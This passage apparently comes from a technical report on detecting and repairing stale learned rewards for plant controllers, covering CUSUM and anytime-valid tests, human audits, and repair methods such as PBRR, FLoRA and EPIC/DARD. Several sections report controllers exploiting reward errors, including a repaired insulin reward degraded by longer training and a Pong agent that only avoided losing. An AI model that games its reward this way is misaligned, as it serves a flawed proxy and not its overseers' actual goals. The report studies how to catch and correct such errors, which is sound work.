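The 85% is an estimate. If it came from 200 comparisons, its standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 80%. At that rate, the rule of 11 disagreements would raise a false alarm 23% of the time. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured a similar problem in language models that choose among written options. When they set a confidence threshold from the estimated accuracy alone, accuracy fell below the guaranteed level in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that allowed for sampling error kept the guarantee in all 190. Engineers can guard against false alarms by testing against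 the low end of the plausible range, but this requires more comparisons.

Agreement can also fall because the new pairs are harder to judge. People answer less consistently when two segments are similar, so if the segments in the new pairs are more alike than those in the old pairs, agreement drops even if the reward is still valid. A fairer benchmark is the agreement the reward predicts for the new pairs, which is the probability it gives to the segment it scores higher, averaged over those pairs.

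### Watching every comparison

A single test suits a known date, such as a retrofit. Wear has no date, so engineers need to keep testing as comparisons arrive. The CUSUM procedure from the previous section does this with a running total:

1. Start the total at 0.
2. After each disagreement, add ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.693.
3. After each agreement, subtract 0.194, because ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.194.
4. If the total is below 0, set it back to 0.
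5. Raise the alarm when the total passes 6.9, which is ln(1,000).

One disagreement followed by two agreements leaves the total at 0.305, and two more disagreements raise it to 1.691. Ten disagreements in a row trigger the alarm. The total tends to climb only when agreement is below about 78%, so this version can barely detect a fall from 85% to 80%.

This threshold keeps false alarms at least 1,000 comparisons apart on average. After the fall to 70%, the total rises by an average of 0.3 × 0.693 − 0.7 × 0.194 = 0.072 per comparison. Detection therefore takes about 96 comparisons, or about ten weeks at ten comparisons a week.

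The next table gives the number of new comparisons needed to detect falls of different sizes. Each CUSUM detector has step sizes calculated for the fall in its row, and all use the threshold of 6.9.

| Agreement falls from 85% to | Comparisons for a single test | Average CUSUM delay | CUSUM delay at ten comparisons a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 340 | 764 comparisons | 76 weeks |
| 70% | about 43 | 96 comparisons | 10 weeks |
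| 50% | about 10 | 21 comparisons | 2 weeks |

CUSUM looks slow beside the single test because its threshold of 6.9 is very cautious. That threshold guarantees an average of at least 1,000 comparisons between false alarms, but a standard approximation puts the true average above 20,000 for the detector tuned to 70%. Lowering that detector's threshold to about 3.8 would reduce the average gap to roughly 1,000 comparisons and the delay to about 45. Repeating the 43-comparison test indefinitely would give a false alarm about every 880 comparisons, so CUSUM offers a better trade-off at the lower threshold. Engineers should check the lower threshold by simulation before relying on it.

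They can also run the 70% and 50% detectors side by side, because nobody knows in advance how far agreement will fall. Raising both thresholds to 7.6 keeps the guaranteed gap at 1,000 comparisons and lengthens the delays only to about 106 and 23.

These figures assume that answers are independent. Ten comparisons that reuse the same two batches, or come from one tired operator on one afternoon, provide less information than ten independent ones, and a run of related disagreements can trigger the alarm by itself.

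### Tests that allow repeated looks

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if engineers run it once. If they collect and test 43 new comparisons every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%.

Anytime-valid tests remove this problem. One such test keeps a score that starts at 1, doubles after each disagreement, and is multiplied by 0.82 (0.70/0.85) after each agreement. If agreement is still 85%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.82 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, there is then at most a 1 in 20 chance that the score ever reaches 20, however many comparisons engineers collect and however often they check it. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use a test of this type to stop language-model agents that are heading for a wrong answer. They also prove that multiplying by the ratio of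 the two probabilities, as here, gathers evidence faster on average than any other valid score.

If the reward is already stale when the test begins, the score reaches 20 after about 42 comparisons on average. That is close to the number the single test needs, and engineers can stop early when the evidence is strong.

The score works badly as a permanent monitor, though. While the reward is valid, agreements shrink the score, typically to around 0.002 after 100 comparisons. If agreement then falls to 70%, the score takes about 85 comparisons to get back to 1. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total cannot go below zero. But it will eventually raise a false alarm on any plant, so its guarantee covers the average gap between false alarms, not the chance of ever having one.

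Averaging over the whole history causes a similar delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a model's average error since deployment began. If a reward matches people's choices 85% of the time for 200 comparisons and 70% of the time for the next 100, the average is still 80%. This measure suits a new installation better than a plant that has run well for years.

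Engineers may not know the agreement rates before and after a change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends change detection to cases where the exact probabilities can't be specified. Its limits on false alarms hold for yes-or-no data without large-sample approximations, but the method still needs a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable rates. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a later method, the backward confidence sequence, that detects a change from any level to any other.

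### Which pairs to show

The number of comparisons needed depends on which runs are paired. With worn bearings, the share of operators who prefer fast running to slow falls from 62% to 27%. A CUSUM detector built for this pair adds 0.661 when an operator chooses slow and subtracts 0.839 when the operator chooses fast. After the wear, it gains an average of 0.257 per comparison, so it reaches its alarm threshold of 6.9 in about 27 comparisons. Comparing two slow runs with equally little vibration would never reveal the fault. If only one pair in five sets fast against slow and the other pairs are uninformative, detection takes about 134 comparisons.

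An engineer who suspects a fault can therefore choose pairs for which that fault should change the answer. The step sizes must then come from the probabilities for those pairs, because the 85% average applies to randomly chosen pairs. For the pump, the old probability is the learned reward's prediction, and the new one comes from the same reward with a vibration penalty added. The test should still include some randomly drawn pairs, since pairs chosen to reveal vibration can miss a problem that nobody suspects.

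Dueling-bandit algorithms can choose which pairs to compare when no particular fault is suspected. They repeatedly pick two options, observe which one wins, and try to find the option that beats all others. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) covers the case where the winning chances change suddenly. Its Monitored Dueling Bandits algorithm monitors every pair, or 45 pairs for ten options. Its DETECT algorithm first identifies the likely best option and then monitors only the nine pairs that contain it. Those nine are enough to detect a change in the best option, because any new best option must beat the old one.

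For a plant, the same reasoning favours comparing the controller's current behaviour with alternatives. If operators start to prefer an alternative, the reward is leading the controller to the wrong behaviour. An error in ranking two bad ways of running the plant matters less, because the controller would choose neither.

DETECT keeps a window of recent results for each pair and raises an alarm when the number of wins in the two halves of the window differs too much. It needs no prior estimate of either rate, but its guarantee requires many comparisons. For the pump's fall from 62% to 27% and a total budget of 1,000 comparisons, the published formula gives a window of about 1,770 comparisons on that one pair. CUSUM needs 27 because engineers specify both rates in advance. In 500 simulated problems, DETECT handled sudden changes better than an algorithm designed for fixed preferences. Kolpaczki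 and colleagues leave gradual drift to future work.

Comparisons also differ in the effort they require. A single operator can judge a pair of charts in a minute, while a panel of experts takes longer but is more reliable. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) presents an algorithm that alternates between a low-effort observation and a more informative one. It uses the informative observation while the running total of evidence for a change is at or above zero. When the total falls below zero, it switches to the low-effort observation for a limited number of steps. Lubenia and Banerjee prove that the detection delay stays within a constant of the delay from using the informative observation every time. The proof requires that either observation could reveal the change by itself, so reactor readings could not serve as the low-effort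 observation for the clogged filter.

### Auditing cases where the reward is confident

To save effort, engineers may ask people to compare only pairs whose ranking under the reward is uncertain, as many active-learning methods do. The test then doesn't check the pairs that the reward ranks with high confidence, and those rankings affect the controller most strongly.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) simulates this problem in software development. A team automatically scores each proposed change to a language-model product. It releases changes with high scores at once, rejects those with low scores, and tests the rest on users. Partway through the simulation, very high scores begin to go with worse results for users. About 31% of the released changes then fail to help users, although the rule was supposed to keep that share below 10%.

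A monitor given only the results of user trials on middling changes detected the break in 1.7% of runs. When the team also ran user trials on a random 40% of the changes it would have released without one, the same kind of monitor detected the break in 96% of runs, at a median of 3.5 rounds after it began. The team released about 19 changes per round, so detection took roughly 27 of these extra trials. Each was a full trial with a numerical result, which is much more informative than one person's choice between two segments.

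Schultzberg also proves that no analysis of the unaudited data can solve the problem, because those data are compatible with any failure rate among the released changes. In the simulation, the team released 59 changes per run that failed to help users when it did no audits, 31 when it refitted its rule to the audit results, and 23 when it tested those results for a break.

Netflix has tried having people audit a language model on a live service. The model checks short texts that explain why the service recommends a title (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*). Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts, including some that the model rejected. The team treats the majority rating as correct and scores both the model and the individual raters against it. The model triggers an alert if it scores more than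 two standard deviations below the average rater.

This benchmark adjusts for difficult weeks, because hard texts lower the human scores too. On a plant, the same adjustment could hide a stale reward. If worn bearings make the operators disagree, their scores spread out and the reward's score can fall further before it triggers an alert. The model triggered no alert in five weeks, so the trial does not show how quickly the audit would detect a real change.

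The Netflix raters noticed problems that didn't show up in the scores, such as explanations that likened two stand-up specials with the same tags but very different cultural backgrounds. Asking plant operators for a short reason with each answer could also reveal such problems. A few operators who write "too much vibration" may identify the fault long before the running total reaches 6.9.

### Judging old recordings again

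Agreement can fall because the plant has changed or because people's priorities have. Engineers can distinguish the two by mixing some of the original recordings into the new sessions. If people still answer the old pairs as before and agreement falls only on the new pairs, the cause lies in the plant or its sensors. If agreement falls on the old pairs as well, people's priorities have probably changed. This is a proposed design, and no published study appears to have tried it on a learned reward for a plant. The Netflix audit, for example, samples only new texts.

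For the pump, the method separates the causes discussed earlier. The table shows how operators who follow the Bradley-Terry model would compare fast and slow running.

| What changed | Agreement on old recordings | Agreement on new recordings | Share preferring fast in new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Bearings wear | 62% | 27% | 27% |
| Sensor shows half the error | 62% | 38% | 62% |
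| Electricity price doubles | 38% | 38% | 38% |

Agreement on the old recordings identifies the price rise. About 25 answers are enough to distinguish 62% from 38%, with the same error rates as the single test. The last column distinguishes worn bearings from the faulty sensor. With worn bearings, operators now prefer slow running, while with the faulty sensor they still prefer fast running but the reward now favors slow.

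Engineers should compare overall preference rates rather than check whether each person repeats an earlier answer, because answers can differ even when nothing has changed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers match only 53% of the time on a pair that splits people 62 to 38, and 91% of the time on a pair whose rewards differ by 3.

If nobody has a reliable agreement rate from before the change, the old pairs can provide one, since the same people judge them in the same sessions as the new pairs. This takes more comparisons because both rates are now uncertain. Distinguishing 85% agreement on old pairs from 70% on new ones takes about 93 comparisons of each kind, or 19 weeks at ten comparisons a week in total.

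The control can mislead when people judge by what they expect to happen next, as the penicillin expert did. If the culture has since degenerated, the expert may give biomass less weight in the old recordings too, and a change in the plant will look like a change in priorities. Telling judges which version of the plant each recording shows reduces this risk but also lets them guess which answers the engineers expect. Staff changes cause similar confusion, so at least some of the original judges should take part.

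Old comparisons can also expose a sensor fault without any new judgements. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) take pairs of language-model answers with known human preferences and alter them in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as adding typing errors or translating them. They measure how much these changes lower the probability that the reward gives to the preferred answer. To judge whether the average drop could be chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual drops many times and count how often the new average is at least as large as the original. Because each pair serves as its own control, a modest number of pairs can reveal a small drop.

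Of the 26 reward models tested, 21 failed the audit on everyday conversation. Ten of the models were also used to train language models on altered text, and the worse a reward model did in the audit, the worse its language model performed, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

An engineer who suspects the pump's temperature sensor could halve the temperature errors in the old recordings and recalculate the rewards. The predicted share preferring fast running would fall from 62% to 44%, even though the operators' old answers are still correct. This method cannot detect worn bearings, because wear changes which answer is correct, and only new judgements can show what the correct answer is now.

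## When is recalibrating the old reward enough?

Engineers who find that a learned reward has gone stale can often repair it with much less data than they needed to train it. From smallest to largest, the possible repairs are:

1. Correct the readings that the reward receives.
2. Rescale its scores.
3. Add an input for the condition of the equipment.
4. Learn a correction to the old scores.
5. Train a new reward.

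Recalibration covers everything short of training a new reward.

### Correcting the readings

If a sensor has changed but people's preferences have not, correcting the sensor's readings is enough to make the old reward work again. For example, if the pump's temperature sensor shows half the true error, doubling that value before it reaches the reward restores the original scores without new human comparisons.

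Before a planned sensor replacement, engineers can run the old and new sensors side by side over the plant's whole operating range and fit a curve that converts new readings into old ones. The curve should reproduce what the old sensor would have shown, even if that sensor was inaccurate. If the old sensor always read 0.3 °C low, the reward's limits are based on those low readings, so engineers must subtract 0.3 °C from an accurate new sensor's readings. After an unexpected fault, a portable reference instrument or laboratory samples can supply the data for the curve.

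The same repair works for some actuator faults. For the reactor's worn feed valve, the reward can take the measured flow as input instead of the command. In principle, engineers could also map a retrained dynamics model's internal representation back to the old model's. This might have helped Orsula and colleagues' damaged space robots.

No mapping can recover information that a sensor has lost. A stuck sensor, for example, gives the same reading at every temperature. Doubling a weak signal also doubles its noise, which matters most near a limit.

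### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c changes the predicted probabilities to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(c · (R(B) − R(A))))

A positive c changes how confident the reward's predictions are, but the segment with the higher partial return still has the higher probability. On the pump with worn bearings, the old reward puts fast running 0.5 ahead and predicts that 62% of operators prefer it. Setting c to 2 raises the prediction to 73%, and setting it to 0.5 lowers it to 56%. As c approaches zero, the prediction approaches 50%, but only 27% of operators prefer fast running. Matching their answers would require c = −2, which would also make the reward favour hot water and high power use.

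Rescaling also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies every policy's expected return by c. But the best policy can change if training adds another term to the reward, such as an electricity bill, because c then changes the relative weight of the two terms.

Rescaling is useful when people become more or less consistent, for example after a change of staff. If every difference in reward counts half as much, accuracy on a pair that people used to judge correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. A rescaled reward predicts this drop, so engineers are less likely to mistake the drop for a sign that the reward is stale.

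### Adding an input for equipment health

A controller can take wear into account even if its reward does not. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives each joint of a simulated robot a health value from 1 (full strength) to 0 (disabled). The simulator multiplies each commanded action by the health of its joint. A neural network called HealthNet estimates these values from the ten most recent observations and actions. The policy receives the estimates along with its usual readings, as does the critic (a network that estimates long-run value during training), but the reward does not receive them.

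The table compares this controller with an ordinary one and with one that trained on weakened joints but had no health estimates. All the tests used weakened joints.

| Task | Ordinary controller | Trained on weakened joints | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged Go2, flat ground (return) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Two-legged Cassie, flat ground (return) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes (success) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

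The controller did much better when it could tell which joints were weak than when it had only experienced damage. A version with one overall health score reached 82% of the full method's performance. These results are averages over three random seeds in simulation. Zhang and colleagues leave real hardware and combined sensor and actuator faults to future work.

This approach suits a plant whose reward is still valid, but it would leave the old reward ranking fast running above slow running on the worn pump.

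Changing that ranking requires a new term in the reward, such as the vibration penalty −w × v. Suppose the vibration v is 1 when the worn pump runs fast and 0 otherwise. If 27% of operators prefer fast running, its reward should be 1.0 lower than that of slow running. The old reward made it 0.5 higher, so w must be 1.5. With 50 independent comparisons, the standard error of w is about 0.3. If the old reward's 0.5 difference was accurate, this is precise enough to show that w is above 0.5, the value at which the ranking flips.

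An overall health index needs more care than a vibration reading because it barely changes during a run. A term such as −w × (1 − health) therefore nearly cancels when two segments from the same day are compared, and it doesn't reward the controller for slowing down. The index has to multiply something the controller can change, as in −w × (1 − health) × speed. If the index is estimated from the controller's own actions, the controller might also learn to improve the estimate without protecting the machine.

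### Learning a correction with PBRR

Sometimes engineers know that the reward is wrong but not which term is missing. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) introduce in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keeps the old reward and adds a neural network g:

new reward(s, a, s′) = old reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

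The penicillin reactor's hybrid reward had the same additive form. PBRR differs in how it chooses comparisons and fits g. It needs a reference policy, such as an earlier controller or a set of simple operating rules, and repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record runs of that policy and of the reference policy.
3. Ask people to compare each run of one with each run of the other.
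4. Fit g again to all the comparisons collected so far.

The comparisons concentrate on behaviour that the current reward encourages, so they are likely to expose its harmful errors. To fit g, PBRR sorts the pairs by whether the old reward agrees with the person's choice and minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = preference loss
 + λ₁ · average over agreed pairs of [g(A)² + g(B)²]
 + λ₂ · average over disputed pairs of g(preferred run)²

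Here g(A) is the discounted sum of g over run A. The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward. The penalty on agreed pairs discourages changes where the old reward already ranks the runs correctly. In a disputed pair, g could raise the score of the preferred run or lower the score of the rejected one, and the penalty on disputed pairs favours the second.

With the preference loss alone, g tends to raise the score of whatever the reference policy does. In one test, an agent had to water tomatoes in a small grid, and the reference policy watered only some of them. Without the penalties, the repaired reward made the agent copy the reference policy and ignore the other tomatoes. The penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ both equal 10 divided by the number of agreed pairs, so the penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate.

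On the worn pump, g has to lower the score for fast running by 1.5 points relative to slow running. If every operator preferred slow, the penalty on disputed pairs would make g apply the whole change to fast running. But 27% prefer fast, and their answers count as agreed pairs. If g can set the two scores separately, the loss is lowest when fast falls by about 1.0 and slow rises by about 0.5. This puts the two settings in the right order, but slow running may score too high relative to a medium speed that nobody has compared.

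### How well PBRR worked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with faulty hand-written rewards. They generated the preferences from a Bradley-Terry model of the true reward instead of asking people.

| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Tomatoes look watered whenever the agent visits a sprinkler | 361 |
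| Merging traffic on a motorway | Counts average speed, so vehicles block the slip road | 361 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of health | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR's controllers did substantially better than every rival method's on three tasks and, on the traffic task, matched those of a method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every rival and outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. In repeat tests with nine random seeds, no rival did significantly better than PBRR after the first round of comparisons.

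These comparison counts are small for a simulation but large for a plant. At ten comparisons a week, one round of 361 would take 36 weeks. But those 361 comparisons involve only 38 runs, because PBRR compares each of 19 runs of the current policy with each of 19 reference runs. An expert who ranked the 38 runs might provide much of the same information with less work.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards, the same test that McKinney and colleagues used to expose fragile rewards. The new policies performed nearly as well as possible on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks after the same amount of training as during the repair. With longer training, performance held steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated on the insulin task, so the repaired insulin reward still had errors that longer training could exploit.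 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. Engineers who want to train for longer should ask for new comparisons of the resulting behaviour.

### Using PBRR on a learned reward

PBRR was built for hand-written rewards, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test it on a stale reward learned from comparisons. Its loss does not require the reward to be a formula, but several conditions must hold for PBRR to work on a learned reward.

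The old reward must still contain useful information. PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato grid when the starting reward was a random neural network. A reward that still ranks most pairs correctly on the changed plant is a much better starting point.

PBRR works best when the old reward's errors are scores that are too high. Worn bearings fit this pattern because the old reward overrates fast running. Stronger brakes may not fit it, since the old reward would underrate a fast approach that is now safe. PBRR also repaired rewards that were too low in places, but in the tomato grid this took more comparisons.

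PBRR assumes that the old reward's scores for a pair of runs are sound when that reward ranks the pair correctly. But a learned reward can rank runs correctly for the wrong reason, as the feeding robot's did when it used the signed difference between the spoon and the mouth. PBRR's penalty on correctly ranked pairs would then preserve the error.

The reference policy must behave differently from the current one. The pump's old controller would be a poor reference because it runs fast, as does a controller retrained on the old reward, so comparing the two would show nothing about slow running. In the benchmarks, a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the usual ones, which suggests that how much the reference differs from the current policy matters more than how well it performs. On a real reactor, engineers would have to run such a random policy only in a simulator.

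Progress can also stop once the current policy beats the reference. People then prefer the current policy to the reference, the old reward ranks the two the same way, and the penalty discourages further changes, even if a third policy would be better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a policy that stays the same from one round to the next is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes that people judge decisions without error and compare every possible pair of runs from the two policies.

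### Changing a small part of the network with FLoRA

Engineers can also adjust the old reward network itself, which is called fine-tuning, but this can go wrong when there is little data. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reward for closing a drawer on 200 comparisons that favoured closing it from the right. The network then gave high scores to only a narrow range of states and actions. A robot trained on it avoided the left side but could, for instance, push the table instead of closing the drawer. They call this catastrophic reward forgetting, meaning that the network fits the new preferences so closely that it no longer rewards the original task.

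FLoRA limits how much the network can change. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. FLoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + B · A

If W is 256 × 256, B can be 256 × 16 and A can be 16 × 256. Training then adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 65,536. B starts at zero, so the adapted reward starts as an exact copy of the old one. The change is called low-rank because the product BA can alter the layer's output in only 16 independent directions.

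Marta and colleagues compared FLoRA with ordinary fine-tuning on six simulated tasks, using between 20 and 400 new comparisons. The original rewards had needed between 500 and 20,000. A formula labelled the comparisons, and about 10% of its labels were wrong. They tested each task with two amounts of data. FLoRA scored higher than fine-tuning on the original task in all 12 tests and on the new preference in eight. For button pressing with 200 comparisons, FLoRA scored 1,044 on the original task and fine-tuning scored 210.

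They then moved policies trained in simulation onto two real robots. A four-legged Spot had to follow a person while staying on one side, and a Franka arm had to close a drawer slowly. The table includes SURF, a method that adds comparisons labelled by the reward network itself.

| Result on the real robot | FLoRA | SURF | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot: success | 65% | 75% | 10% |
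| Spot: near collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Franka: distance the drawer moved | 2.58 cm | 1.40 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Franka: average speed | 0.018 m/s | 0.029 m/s | 0.023 m/s |

SURF led on Spot by two successful runs out of 20, while FLoRA had six fewer near collisions. The Franka results come from six runs per method. No method closed the drawer completely, because its spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

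These experiments changed the preferences but not the machines, so the results are most relevant to cases like a rise in electricity prices. If bearings wear, FLoRA could adjust how the reward scores its existing inputs, but it could not add a vibration reading that the network had never received. Marta and colleagues also warn that low-rank changes may be too small when a network needs major revision.

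*PrefO2O* is an option between correcting a reward and collecting comparisons for a new one. It matches pairs of new segments with similar pairs that people have already judged, copies the old answers, and gives poor matches less weight. The copied answers help adapt the reward without new human judgements. This could help when a new machine produces familiar kinds of good and bad behaviour. On the worn pump, however, the method could copy the old answer that a fast run is better than a slow one.

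### Comparing the old and repaired rewards

Before training a controller on a repaired reward, engineers can measure how much it differs from the old one. Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because rescaling and potential shaping change them without changing the best policies. Gleave and colleagues (2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes both effects. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) describe EPIC in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*.

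EPIC first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently from recorded data. The averages cancel any potential shaping. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

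Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1. In the drawer task, Marta and colleagues found that the distance from the original reward was 0.216 for FLoRA's reward and 0.327 for the fine-tuned one. These distances correspond to correlations of 0.91 and 0.79, so FLoRA preserved more of the old reward.

EPIC needs no dynamics model, so its result does not depend on one version of the plant. But drawing S and S′ independently creates impossible transitions, such as a reactor that goes from empty to full in one step. A learned reward may give these arbitrary scores. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) avoids most of them by using a dynamics model to choose the next states:

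C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

The model predicts S′ from s and S″ from s′. DARD then calculates the same correlation and distance as EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both measures, EPIC and DARD, on a simulated two-joint arm. A policy trained on the true reward had an average return of 82.4. A policy trained on a reward fitted directly to scores reached 82.3, but one trained on a reward fitted to computer-generated preferences reached only 32.8. With data from random actions, EPIC wrongly placed the preference-fitted reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the score-fitted reward. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the preference-fitted reward and 0.050 for the score-fitted one.

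DARD's advantage depends on a dynamics model that still matches the plant. If two rewards differ only on transitions that appear in neither the model nor the recordings, DARD may treat them as equivalent. A model of the pump with good bearings would never predict vibration, so engineers should update the model and include recordings from the worn pump before using DARD. DARD is also sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, as they may in a plant that takes readings every second. In a simulated maze, the DARD distance between a learned reward and the true one fell from 0.195 to 0.016 when Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer.

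EPIC's problem with impossible transitions is smaller when the reward depends only on the state and action, because an impossible next state can't affect the reward. EPIC may still pair a recorded state with an action that nobody would take there.

The distance between two rewards measures how much the reward changed, but not whether the change was right. Wulfe and colleagues suggest comparing a retrained reward with a trusted earlier version and, if the distance is large, inspecting where they differ. For a worn plant, measuring the distance separately in different conditions would help. A repair for vibration should change scores when the pump vibrates more than normal and leave them almost unchanged otherwise. If the distance is zero in both conditions, the repair has at most rescaled or reshaped the old reward, and people still need to judge the new behaviour.

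### Where recalibration fails

Missing inputs limit every kind of correction. Suppose a plant alternates between a worn pump and a good one, and the reward's inputs include neither vibration nor which pump is running. In a set of comparisons split equally between the pumps, about 45% of answers favour running fast. A correction fitted to those answers would make the controller run both pumps slowly, which is wrong for the good one. Collecting more answers would make the average more precise, but the reward still couldn't distinguish the pumps.

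Several changes at once can hide one another. If the bearings wear and the temperature sensor shows half the error, the old reward ranks slow running higher, as most operators now do. Agreement rises from 62% on the original pump to 73%, so the reward appears to have improved. But if a technician replaces the sensor, the reward will favour fast running again and agreement will fall to 27%. Engineers should correct the readings before they collect comparisons for any other repair. Otherwise, that repair may compensate for a fault that someone later fixes.

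New comparisons can also cover too little of the operating range. PBRR's penalties apply only to runs that people have compared, so nothing directly restrains g elsewhere. If all the new comparisons come from hot days with a heavy load, g may also change the scores for winter operation. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding old comparisons from conditions where the reward still works. These mostly count as agreed pairs, so they keep g near zero without new human effort. The inputs must distinguish those conditions from the changed ones, or the old and new comparisons will conflict.

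It also makes sense to hold out some new comparisons from across the whole operating range and test the repaired reward on them. If it still does badly even though its inputs are correct and complete, keeping the old scores may hurt more than it helps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest learning a reward from scratch when no informative starting reward exists.

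## How does continual feedback keep up with drift?

If a plant keeps wearing, correcting the reward once won't keep it valid. Continual feedback means collecting comparisons throughout operation, refitting the reward to them, and giving old ones less weight. Engineers have to decide how fast to reduce that weight, because reducing it too slowly makes the reward reflect preferences that no longer apply, while reducing it too quickly bases the reward on too few comparisons.

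*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) popularized asking for comparisons throughout training. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and video-game players on people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. To test whether continual comparisons mattered, they also tried gathering every comparison at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a controller that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the ball went back and forth endlessly. The controller had reached situations that the early clips did not show, and the reward captured only part of the goal.

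In that test, the game's score supplied the answers in place of people, and the game never changed. Old comparisons therefore stayed correct, and the team could keep them all at full weight. On a worn plant, some old comparisons are wrong for the equipment as it is now.

### How many comparisons to keep

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, which fits the reward to only the latest W comparisons. If the pump's bearings wear steadily, and the share of operators who prefer fast running to slow falls from 62% to 27% over 350 comparisons of that pair, the drift v is 0.001 per comparison. An engineer can estimate the current share by averaging the last W answers.

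This estimate has two sources of error. Each answer is a yes or a no, with a standard deviation s of about 0.5, so chance contributes s²/W to the squared error. The answers are also W/2 comparisons old on average, so the estimate is too high by about vW/2. Together:

squared error ≈ s²/W + v²W²/4

A longer window reduces the noise but increases the lag. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

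W = (2s²/v²)^(1/3)

For s = 0.5 and v = 0.001, that is about 79 comparisons. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Comparisons in the window | Error from noise | Error from lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 1.0 | 11.2 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| 79 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 160 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 320 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 16.2 |

Engineers don't need to know the rate of wear precisely, because a window half or twice the best length raises the error by less than a third. At ten comparisons a week, the best window covers eight weeks, and the estimate lags the plant by about four weeks. Engineers can limit the harm during this lag by penalising the controller for straying far from a trusted older policy, but *Controllable AI* points out that such a penalty does not repair a stale reward.

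Asking for comparisons more often reduces the combined error, but slowly. Twenty comparisons a week instead of ten would halve the drift between one comparison and the next, which would cut the error from 6.9 points to 5.5. Halving the error would take eight times as many comparisons.

The calculation covers a single pair of settings, but a reward network has to rank many kinds of behaviour. Gerold and colleagues used 2,133 comparisons for the penicillin reactor, and collecting that many at ten a week would take four years. A window short enough to follow the wear may therefore contain far too few comparisons to train the whole network.

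### Discounting old comparisons

Exponential discounting reduces the weight of old comparisons gradually. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply each comparison's term in the Bradley-Terry loss by a power of γ, a number between 0 and 1:

loss = − Σ γ^age · ln P(preferred segment beats the other)

The age is the number of time steps since the person answered, and γ = 1 gives the ordinary loss. (This γ discounts old data, whereas the γ in earlier formulas discounted future rewards.)

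For the pump, setting γ to 0.975 per comparison matches the window of 79 in both noise and average age. The noise equals that of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 79 equally weighted answers, and the answers' average age is γ/(1 − γ) = 39 comparisons. An answer loses half its weight after 27 more comparisons and keeps 8% of its original weight after 100.

Son and colleagues tested the discounted loss on language models. They applied it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward, and called the result non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). In one experiment, 10,000 comparisons had time stamps from 1 to 100. One automatic judge labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones, and the test used the later judge's preferences. NS-DPO predicted those preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO when nearly all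 the answers changed and the switch came late.

The advantage comes from the weights. With a switch at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but at γ = 0.95 they carry 65% of the total weight.

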